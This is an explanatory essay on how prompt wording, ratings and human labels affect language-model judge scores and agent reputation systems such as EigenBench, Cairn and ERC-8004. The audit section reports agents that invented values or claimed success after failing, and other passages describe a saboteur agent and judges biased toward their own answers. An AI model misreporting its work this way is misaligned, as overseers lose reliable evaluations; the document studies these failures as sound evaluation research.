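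In practice, the weights are fairly even. Scores for kindness in a group of five models ranged from 1567 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1419 for DeepSeek v3, which correspond to 29% and 13% of the trust. With these weights, the five models' independent errors would average out about as well as those of 4.6 equally weighted judges. The premise would therefore do limited harm in this group if false and bring limited benefit if true.

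### What a vague prompt does

A vague constitution gives judges less guidance, so their choices become more random and the shares within each row of the matrix become more equal. Suppose that under a clear prompt, every judge divides its trust among models A, B and C as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Since the rows are identical, it makes no difference how the judges are weighted, and the scores are also (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If 60% of each row is uniform noise under a vague prompt, model A's share falls to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.40.

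| Model | Trust, clear prompt | Elo, clear prompt | Trust, vague prompt | Elo, vague prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1570 | 0.40 | 1532 |
| B | 0.30 | 1482 | 0.32 | 1493 |
| C | 0.20 | 1411 | 0.28 | 1470 |

The gap between first and last falls from 159 points to 62. The order is still right, but a further error can now change it more easily. Moving 0.03 of the trust from B to C would put C ahead under the vague prompt but not under the clear one.

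Ties have a similar effect. The row (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) corresponds to strengths of 5, 3 and 2 with a judge that never declares a tie. If the strengths stay the same but λ rises to 1, the row becomes about (0.44, 0.32, 0.25) and the gap falls to 99 points. When Chang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku play 20 historical figures, the fitted values of λ were between 1.15 and 1.62, which would reduce the gap in this example to between 95 and 85 points. Some ties are correct, because two answers can be equally good. But EigenBench also records a tie when a judge contradicts itself after the answers' order is swapped, and a judge that guesses separately in each order will contradict itself half the time.

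### What a slanted prompt does

A slanted prompt biases all the judges in the same direction. If a constitution for kindness is worded so that longer answers seem kinder, every judge gives more trust to the model that writes the longest answers. If every judge's row in the trust matrix shifts by the same amount, the scores shift by that amount too, however the judges are weighted.

Trust weighting makes matters worse if the favoured model is also the judge most affected by the slant. In this invented example, model A writes long answers and, as a judge, has a particular liking for them:

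| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair prompt, every judge's row | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Slanted prompt, judge A's row | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Slanted prompt, rows of judges B and C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Slanted prompt, plain average of the rows | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Slanted prompt, EigenTrust | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

EigenTrust begins with equal weights, which give A a score of 0.50. That score becomes A's weight as a judge, which raises its score to 0.55. Repeating this step raises the score to 0.565 and eventually to 0.571. The slant adds 89 Elo points to A's score in a plain average and another 23 with trust weighting.

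Trust weighting can also reduce a slant. If A gave itself 0.40 while the other two judges each gave it 0.70, the plain average would be 0.60 and the EigenTrust score 0.54. The effect therefore depends on how the favoured model judges. Since language models tend to favour their own output, trust weighting probably reinforces a slant more often than it reduces one.

Chang and colleagues tested a deliberate bias in only some of the judges. They told copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to include the word "plebeian" in their answers and, when judging, to prefer answers that contained it. They then added up to five of these copies to a group of three ordinary personas. The copies' scores rose quickly as their number grew, even though they didn't always follow the instruction. The researchers expect that, with a more forceful prompt, the copies would have dominated the ranking once they were in the majority.

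The three ordinary personas' scores hardly changed, but the researchers had held their average fixed, so this shows only that the three kept their positions relative to each other. A slanted constitution could similarly leave most comparisons intact while raising one model far above its proper place.

### How far the scores can move

Because EigenTrust scores are the stationary distribution of a Markov chain, there are established limits on how far a change in the matrix can move them. Seneta (1988), in *Perturbation of the Stationary Distribution Measured by Ergodicity Coefficients*, gives a simple one. If a new prompt changes the matrix from T to T′ and the scores from t to t′, then

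Σ_j |t′_j − t_j| ≤ (largest total change in any row) / (1 − τ)

The *ergodicity coefficient*, τ, measures how much the judges disagree:

τ = ½ × the largest value of Σ_j |T_ij − T_kj| for any two judges i and k

τ is the share of its trust that one judge would have to move to match another, measured for the two judges that differ most. It is 0 if all judges distribute their trust identically and 1 if two judges have no trusted model in common. In the slanted example, judge A would have to move 0.30 of its trust to match the other two, so τ is 0.30 and the multiplier 1 / (1 − τ) is 1.43.

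A short derivation shows where the bound comes from. Since t′ = t′T′ and t = tT,

t′ − t = t′(T′ − T) + (t′ − t)T

The first term is the average change in the judges' rows, weighted by their new scores. The second is the feedback from the change in the judges' weights. Multiplying t′ − t by T reduces its total size to at most τ times the original. The total change in the scores is therefore at most the largest row change plus τ times the total change, and rearranging gives the bound.

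As in the variance model for averaged scores, the first term reduces errors that differ from judge to judge, but not a prompt error that all judges share. In the vague-prompt example, each row changed by a total of 0.20. The scores also changed by a total of 0.20, which is the limit when τ is 0.

Large amplification requires a jury split into camps. Suppose each of two models gives itself 98% of its trust and the other 2%, so that both have a score of 0.5. If a new prompt leads the first to give itself 96% and the other 4%, its row changes by a total of 0.04. The scores become 0.33 and 0.67, which puts the models 120 Elo points apart, and the total change in scores is 0.33. This is about eight times the row change, while the bound, with τ at 0.96, allows up to 25 times.

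According to Meyer's *Sensitivity of the Stationary Distribution of a Markov Chain* (1994), some scores are sensitive to small changes in the matrix when its second eigenvalue is close to 1, as it is here (0.96).

How much an error changes the scores also depends on the pattern of trust. *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains* (Abbas, Berkhout and Heidergott, 2016) compares several bounds on two kinds of network. In a ring, where each member trusts only itself and its two neighbours, the multiplier in one of these bounds grows in proportion to the number of members. In a star, where everyone connects to a central member, that multiplier doesn't depend on the number of members, but it becomes very large if the outer members keep nearly all their trust for themselves.

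A jury of language models is unlikely to resemble a ring, because EigenBench estimates every judge's trust in every model. Extreme self-trust is also unlikely when the judges don't know whose answers they are reading. If the two most different judges would have to move 15% of their trust to agree, the multiplier is only 1.18. The main risk for such a jury is therefore that a shared error reaches the scores at roughly full size, not that EigenTrust greatly amplifies it.

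The bound also implies that a vague prompt can make the scores look more stable in robustness tests that reword it, because it adds noise to the rows. Mixing 60% uniform noise into every row reduces τ to 40% of its previous value and reduces the effect of any change in the remaining 40% of the row.

### Five lists for conservatism

Chang and colleagues tested the effect of wording by scoring models under five versions of a constitution for conservatism, all based on the philosopher Russell Kirk's ten conservative principles. The standard deviation of a model's score across the five versions was at most 16 Elo points.

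That effect is small relative to the whole scale. A rise of 16 points would take a model from 20% of the trust to about 22%. But when five scores have a standard deviation of 16, the highest and lowest are typically about 37 points apart. The confidence intervals that the researchers report elsewhere don't include this variation, because they come from resampling comparisons made under a single constitution.

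A variation of 16 points matters more when models' scores are close. If two models' scores each vary independently with a standard deviation of 16, a new list would reverse a true gap of 50 points about 1% of the time and a gap of 10 points about a third of the time. Most reversals should be somewhat rarer, because 16 is the largest standard deviation of any model. The gaps on conservatism are often small. In one run, Grok 4 scored 1459 and DeepSeek v3 scored 1461, so their order means very little.

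The shared origin of the five lists also makes the test easier to pass, because it covers different ways of expressing Kirk's principles but not different ideas of what conservatism is. Even lists that draw on Kirk can differ a great deal. One version of the constitution had eleven criteria, including a preference for the response that is "less 'woke'" and another for the response that honours the role of religion. A later version has ten criteria that follow Kirk more closely and mention neither. A list based on a party manifesto could differ even more.

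Stable scores are good evidence only if they also change when the values change, which is the two-sided test that Weng and colleagues applied to safety judges. EigenBench's results on this are mixed. Chang and colleagues scored four models on principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and from OpenAI's Model Spec:

| Model | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
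| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1532 | 1563 | +31 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1516 | 1479 | −37 |
| GPT-4o | 1505 | 1488 | −17 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1442 | 1450 | +8 |

Replacing one company's principles with another's changed the scores by amounts equivalent to standard deviations of 6 to 26 points, which is not clearly more than the change from rewriting a single list. The two documents may describe similar behaviour. The judges' scores may also reflect general quality, with the list having limited influence.

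Kindness and conservatism have much less in common, and comparing the scores on them gives mixed evidence. DeepSeek scored 41 points higher on conservatism than on kindness, while Grok scored only 12 points lower.

The author of a constitution may also slant the scores. Language models helped to write EigenBench's constitutions, and Chang and colleagues ask whether a model gets an unfair advantage from one that it helped to write. Claude Sonnet 4 helped with the constitution for kindness but came second to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so any advantage wasn't enough to put it first, though it may still have had one.

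### Larger shifts from scenarios and personas

Changing the scenarios had a larger effect than rewriting the list. Chang and colleagues scored five models on kindness using questions from r/AskReddit, moral dilemmas from AIRiskDilemmas and opening messages from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations between volunteers and chatbots.

| Model | r/AskReddit | AIRiskDilemmas | Open Assistant | Range |
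|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1567 | 1543 | 1568 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1530 | 1538 | 1460 | 78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1478 | 1433 | 1403 | 75 |
| Grok 4 | 1468 | 1493 | 1559 | 91 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1419 | 1468 | 1448 | 49 |

The standard deviations range from 14 points for Gemini to 47 for Grok. Gemini came first every time, but Grok rose from fourth place to second and GPT-4.1 fell from third to last. The choice of questions therefore deserves at least as much care as the wording of the prompts.

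These shifts aren't necessarily errors, since a model can be kind in casual conversation and less so in a dilemma, but a single Elo score for "kindness" doesn't show that difference. The comparison with the figure of 16 is only approximate, because the shifts come from the constitution for kindness and that figure comes from the one for conservatism.

Changing the group of models had a smaller effect. When Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku joined a group of four, Grok's score fell from 1501 to 1478, while the other three moved by no more than 10 points. The researchers adjusted the scores to keep the original four's average the same. The new members added both answers to compare and judges with their own weights, so the test can't separate the effects of the two.

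Instructions to the models themselves can affect trust scores more than any of this. Chang and colleagues gave five models five personas each, such as a Taoist or a corporate assistant, and scored all 25 combinations on kindness. They attribute 79% of the variance in trust to the persona and 21% to the model. The 79% overstates the persona's effect, because their calculation assigns to the persona all the variance that the models' averages don't explain, including noise and any tendency of a persona to suit one model better than another. Each persona also shaped the model's answers as well as its verdicts, so the result doesn't show how much a persona changes the judging.

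### What the reflection step adds

Chang and colleagues also tested whether judges are more consistent when they write a separate reflection on each answer before choosing between them. Five small models judged the same scenarios with this step and without it, when they reflected and chose in a single reply. The researchers didn't allow ties and looked for two kinds of contradiction. One is choosing a different answer when the order of the two answers is swapped, which a judge that guesses would do half the time. The other is a cycle, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Guessing would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three answers.

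The separate reflections improved several measures of consistency, probably in part because the judge reuses them. In the full procedure, the judge writes one reflection on each answer and sees it again in every comparison involving that answer. Without this step, it reasons afresh each time. Two verdicts based on the same reflection will tend to agree, even if the reflection is wrong.

The judge reads the constitution when it writes its reflections and again when it compares the answers. If a criterion is misleading, it distorts the reflections and every verdict based on them. The judge may become more consistent without becoming more accurate, as some of Han and Kim's juries did after an editor clarified their rubric.

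### Tests against people and known answers

EigenBench uses no correct answers, so its scores have to be checked against something else. In one such check, Chang and colleagues had five models rate their own agreement with each criterion from 1 to 7. Grok gave itself a perfect score for kindness but came fourth on EigenBench, and on conservatism the self-ratings ranked the models in the reverse of EigenBench's order. Self-ratings are a poor standard, though, because a model may describe its values inaccurately.

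Human judgement is a better check. Seven people compared answers from the same group of models, and Chang and colleagues conclude that EigenBench's judgements align closely with those of the human raters. The researchers report an average distance of 0.3133 between human raters, but this includes each rater's distance of zero from themself. Without those seven zeros among the 49 entries, the average is 0.366. The correction favours EigenBench, because people disagree with each other more than the paper suggests, which makes the models' verdicts look closer to the human ones by comparison.

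Seven raters are too few to represent the range of opinion on a subject like kindness or conservatism. Their ratings also can't reveal every flaw in a constitution, since people and models who follow the same slanted criteria can agree closely on verdicts the constitution's writer never intended.

Chang and colleagues tested EigenBench on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. It recovered the models' ranking by accuracy without access to the correct answers, which is good evidence that the comparisons and the eigenvector can produce a sensible ranking. But science questions are a favourable case for the premise behind the weights, since a model that can solve a problem is usually better at recognising a correct solution. It is less clear that a kind model is better at recognising kindness. The researchers also ran this test without a constitution, so it can't show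 how a badly worded one would affect the scores.

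## Whether more ratings or human labels can repair a trust score

Many trust systems update an agent's score after each job, when a person or a judge rates the work. More ratings make the score more certain, but they don't make it correct if every rating comes from the same faulty prompt.

### How a beta reputation grows

A common method is the *beta reputation system*, which Jøsang and Ismail published in 2002. It keeps two counts for each agent, α for good results and β for bad ones, and both start at 1. A rating s between 0 and 1 updates them:

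α ← α + s

β ← β + (1 − s)

The agent's reputation is α / (α + β). A new agent starts at 0.50, and after eight passes and two fails it has 9 / (9 + 3) = 0.75. The two counts also give a standard deviation, which measures the reputation's uncertainty and shrinks as ratings accumulate.

With a language model as the rater, the reputation settles at the rate at which the judge passes the agent's work, which may differ from the rate at which the work is good. Let θ be the share of the agent's work that is good, q₁ the share of good work that the judge passes (its *sensitivity*) and q₀ the share of bad work that it catches (its *specificity*). The pass rate is then

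p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

The first term is the good work that passes, and the second is the bad work that passes. In an invented example, agent A does good work 90% of the time and agent B 60%.

| Prompt | Good work passed | Bad work caught | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 90% | 86.5% | 61.0% |
| Lenient | 98% | 30% | 95.2% | 86.8% |

A company that requires a score of 80% would admit only A under the strict prompt but both agents under the lenient one. Both prompts rank the agents correctly, but to score 80%, an agent has to do good work 82% of the time under the strict prompt and only 36% of the time under the lenient one.

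More ratings make matters worse, because they make the wrong figure look certain. This is how B's reputation develops under the lenient prompt if exactly 86.8% of its work passes:

| Ratings | B's reputation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.01 |

The true figure of 0.60 is still within two standard deviations of the score after ten ratings, but it is 25 standard deviations away after 1,000. The starting value of 0.50, which reflects no evidence, is closer to the true figure than any later score.

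### A reputation service with one rubric

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe Cairn, a service that lets agents look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Cairn builds on the beta reputation. The 2002 system could already give older ratings less weight, depending on how many newer ones had arrived. Cairn goes by age instead, so a rating loses half its weight every three days. Scores based on little evidence also move towards 0.5:

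score = c × reputation + (1 − c) × 0.5, where c = n / (n + 3)

Here n is the total weight of the ratings after fading. One bad rating can't ruin an agent's score. If a new agent's only rating is a 0, its reputation is 1/3 and c is 1/4, so its score is 0.458.

Neither the fading of old ratings nor the pull towards 0.5 removes an error caused by the prompt. If agent B received ten ratings a day under the lenient prompt, its Cairn score would level off at about 0.83, still above the pass mark. Fading helps once someone corrects the prompt, because after nine days the old ratings have only an eighth of their original weight.

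Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations with liars and colluding agents. Unreliable agents' scores were within 0.017 of their true accuracy on average, and the system tolerated dishonest raters as long as they were a minority. But the simulated honest raters always scored correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, so the simulation excluded rubric errors. A flawed rubric would mislead honest raters too, so an honest majority would not protect against it.

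They then tried the rubric on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. One judge, Gemma-4-31B, rated about three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters. On average, 73% of the agents scored above 0.65 and 10% scored below 0.35. The scores barely correlated with the agents' upvotes (0.03). Chard and colleagues conclude that the rubric can distinguish trustworthy agents and popularity cannot. That may be right, but they had no human ratings to check it against. A rubric that rewarded something irrelevant could also produce widely spread scores unrelated to upvotes.

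A second judge, Claude Sonnet, re-rated 3,306 of the comments, and its scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.85. The judges agreed least on comments near the middle of the scale, where their scores differed by 0.23 on average. This comparison is a useful check on the choice of judge, but not on the rubric's wording, which Chard and colleagues don't report varying. If the rubric made both judges too generous by the same amount, the correlation wouldn't change.

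In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) varied how they asked for trust ratings. Their agents negotiated repeatedly in groups of five that included a secret saboteur. After each game, the agents rated one another by one of three methods. With the beta reputation method, the model counted good and bad actions, and a formula converted the counts into a rating. With the rubric, the model scored five predefined behaviours, such as how often a party cast a decisive vote against a deal. With the free-form method, it chose its own criteria.

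The best method depended on the model, though the beta reputation reliably identified the saboteur in every condition. The three methods differ in more than wording, and the beta reputation also handles old evidence differently from the other two. The experiment therefore shows that the way of asking matters, but not how much rewording any one rubric would matter.

### A reputation system without a rubric

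ERC-8004, a standard for recording the identities and reputations of AI agents on public blockchains, has no shared rubric. Anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operator can rate that agent, with almost any number and any label. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 155,000 ratings collected from three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) up to May 2026.

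Averaging can partly cancel out different raters' mistakes, but only if their ratings measure the same thing, and the ratings Xiong and colleagues examined often don't. Under the label "review" on Ethereum, the median rating was 4 but a quarter of the ratings were 86 or more, apparently because some people rated out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and nearly all of those recorded revenue. The study did not examine the effect of wording, and there was no common rubric whose wording it could have tested.

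The number of ratings is also a poor guide to the amount of evidence. At least 98.7% of the records on each blockchain had no proof of payment or link to a task. On Base, a single reviewer rated the same agent up to 1,181 times. If a beta reputation model counted those ratings as separate experiences, the agent's score would have almost no uncertainty, even though the ratings came from one account.

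Many reviewer accounts may also belong to the same people. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base because their accounts traced back to a shared source of funds. Shared funding doesn't prove that accounts are working together, but many of the larger groups of linked accounts also reused the same scores and labels across many agents. Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings would leave 86.8% of the rated agents on Base with none.

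Xiong and colleagues recommend a public register that gives each label a unit, a range and a direction. This would stop people from averaging star ratings with dollar amounts, but it wouldn't ensure that two raters, or two judges with different prompts, mean the same thing by "quality".

### How human labels correct a pass rate

If people label a sample of the work that the judge has graded, they can measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The formula for the pass rate can then be solved for the share of good work:

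θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, from a 1978 paper on medical screening. Under the lenient prompt, agent B's score of 86.8% becomes (0.868 + 0.30 − 1) / (0.30 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.168 / 0.28 = 0.60, and A's 95.2% becomes 0.90. Correcting the strict prompt's scores gives the same two values.

The denominator, known as *Youden's index*, measures how well the judge separates good work from bad. It is 0.85 for the strict prompt and 0.28 for the lenient one, and it would be 0 for a judge that ignored the work. Dividing by a smaller number magnifies errors more, so if B's pass rate is off by one percentage point, the corrected figure is off by 1.2 points under the strict prompt and 3.6 under the lenient one.

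*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language-model judges and derives its margin of error, including the uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates. Under its formula, the prompt can still greatly affect precision after correction. Suppose people label 100 pieces of good work and 100 pieces of bad work, and the judge then grades an unlimited amount of B's work. The 95% margin of error for B is about 4 points with the strict prompt and 14 with the lenient one. If people instead labelled 200 random pieces of B's own work and the company ignored the judge, the margin would be about 7. The lenient judge therefore gives a less precise estimate than human labels alone, though even a 14-point margin is small enough to show that B is below the 80% pass mark.

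Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the correction reduced the bias for all six models they tested, and the 95% intervals contained the human result at least 95% of the time, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges they compared on this task made the corrected estimate more precise than using the same number of human labels directly, although GPT-4.1-mini did so on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

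*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) on 164 labelled pairs, then used them to correct estimates of how often different reviewers' points were similar across 65,704 pairs. The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on all the pairs, as the researchers acknowledge.

### When the correction fails

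That assumption can fail badly when a judge is better at grading one model's work than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges grade two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the results for Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
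|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made an already wrong result much worse. Youden's index was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful.

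*Prediction-powered inference* did better, though it still overstated Gemma's lead. Its basic form takes the judge's average score for all of an agent's work and adds the average of human score minus judge score on a labelled sample of that work. If the lenient judge scored B 26.8 points higher than people did on the sample, B's 86.8% would become 60%. The version Fiedler used also relies less on the judge when the judge is poor. However, every agent needs its own human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers another option, a statistical model that includes the judge's error rates and can let them differ between kinds of output.

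No formula can recover information that the judge never provided. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitored agents that handled customer transactions. It reported no defects in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction scales up the number of defects a judge reports, so it could not help when that number was zero. In such a case, the prompt or the judge has to change.

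Correcting for a suspected bias without checking it against human labels can also do harm. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) removed the effect of length from a judge's choices, on the assumption that judges favour long answers for no good reason. The share of the best SummEval summaries that the judge identified fell from 0.52 to 0.43, because the human raters had also scored longer summaries higher.

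### Why a new prompt needs a new correction

The sensitivity and specificity belong to a judge with a particular prompt. Lee and colleagues assume that the same judge and prompting strategy produced both the labelled sample and the scores to be corrected. If a team changes the prompt and keeps the old error rates, the correction can be worse than none:

| Prompt behind the scores | Prompt behind the error rates | Corrected score for A | Corrected score for B |
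|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Lenient | 90% | 60% |
| Lenient | Strict | 100% | 90% |
| Strict | Lenient | 59% | −32% |

A score of −32% is obviously wrong, but B's 90% looks perfectly plausible and is even further from the truth than the raw 86.8%.

The team can usually measure the new error rates by running the judge with the new prompt on work that people have already labelled, as Fiedler notes about changing the judge. It needs new labels only if the new prompt also changes what counts as good work, for example by adding a criterion that the human raters didn't consider.

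Reputations that build up over time also mix ratings from before and after a change of prompt. Suppose a service with Cairn's three-day half-life switches from the strict prompt to the lenient one. If we ignore the pull towards 0.5, B's score would rise from 61% to 74% in three days and pass 80% after six. B would appear to have improved, though its work had not changed. To correct such a score, the service needs to record which prompt version produced each rating and correct the ratings from each version separately.

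### How many labels a judge can save

If people have to label some of the work anyway, the value of the judge depends on how many labels it saves. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit. They consider pass-or-fail grades and any method that combines a random sample of human labels with unlimited verdicts from a judge and is right on average. Such a method can make each label worth at most

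1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. If the judge agrees with people no more often than the agent does good work, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

The condition is easier to meet than it sounds. If 90% of an agent's work is good, a judge that passed everything would agree with people 90% of the time, so a judge that agrees 88% of the time does worse than one that passes everything. The limit becomes harder for a judge to avoid as agents improve.

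In the example with agents A and B, both prompts can save human labels, but the strict prompt can save far more. With the strict prompt, 100 human labels on B's work could be worth up to 369, and 100 on A's could be worth up to 226. With the lenient prompt, the figures are 120 and 118. A better prompt can therefore reduce the need for human labels, while a poor one loses most of the saving the judge could provide.

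Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible savings on real data. On MMLU, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it was always below two. Replacing the judge's yes-or-no verdict with a probability increased the savings, but pushed the factor above two for only one more model, and only slightly. The models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on the models used.

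A team can get around the limit when judging is much easier than doing the work, as when a judge can run a program and check the result. It can also reuse one set of the judge's error rates for many agents, so that it needs fewer labels per agent. But this relies on the judge having the same error rates with every agent, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test.

### What an audit of recorded scores can detect

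Instead of adding ratings or labels, a team can go back and check the scores it already has. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, built an audit for agent benchmarks that leaves the recorded score unchanged and reports whether to believe it. It makes four checks:

- *Grading:* does the benchmark's own grader give the same result when it runs again on the saved output?
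- *Shortcuts:* did the agent compute its answer, or did it copy or invent the values?
- *Honesty:* did the agent claim success when it had failed?
- *Stability:* do five runs of the same task all end in the same band (pass, partial or fail)?

On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, only 19 of 84 recorded passes cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, 76 of 180 did. The grading and stability checks alone, which depend least on a model's judgement, reduced the passes to 34 and 90 respectively.

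The remaining passes aren't all wrong, because a pass fails the audit if the grader can't run again offline or if just one of the five repeats lands in another band. The stability check's results also vary between sets of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed band on 25% of 87 tasks in one set and on 46% of 50 of those tasks in another.

The audit is good at finding some kinds of invented answer. It flagged 36 of 38 runs in which the researchers planted the correct value without any computation to support it, but only 2 of 45 in which they had a program write the planted value so that it looked computed.

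An error in the grading criteria is harder to find this way, because the audit takes the benchmark's own grader as its standard, and grading the same output again would repeat the error. Sediqin and colleagues' results provide little evidence on this problem, since both benchmarks grade mostly or entirely with fixed tests rather than language models. The audit's own model judge votes three times on each question, but all three votes come from GPT-5.5, so they could share an error. Hand checks covered the shortcut verdicts for two of the models on Agents' Last Exam and all the shortcut verdicts on Terminal-Bench, and found no false accusations.

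To find a prompt error in old scores, someone has to grade the original work again under a different prompt or have people label a sample of it, and both require that the work still exists. Anyone with the Moltbook comments could rate them again under a new rubric, much as Chard and colleagues did with a second judge. Most ERC-8004 ratings are just a number and a label with no link to a task, so no one can use them to find the work and grade it again.
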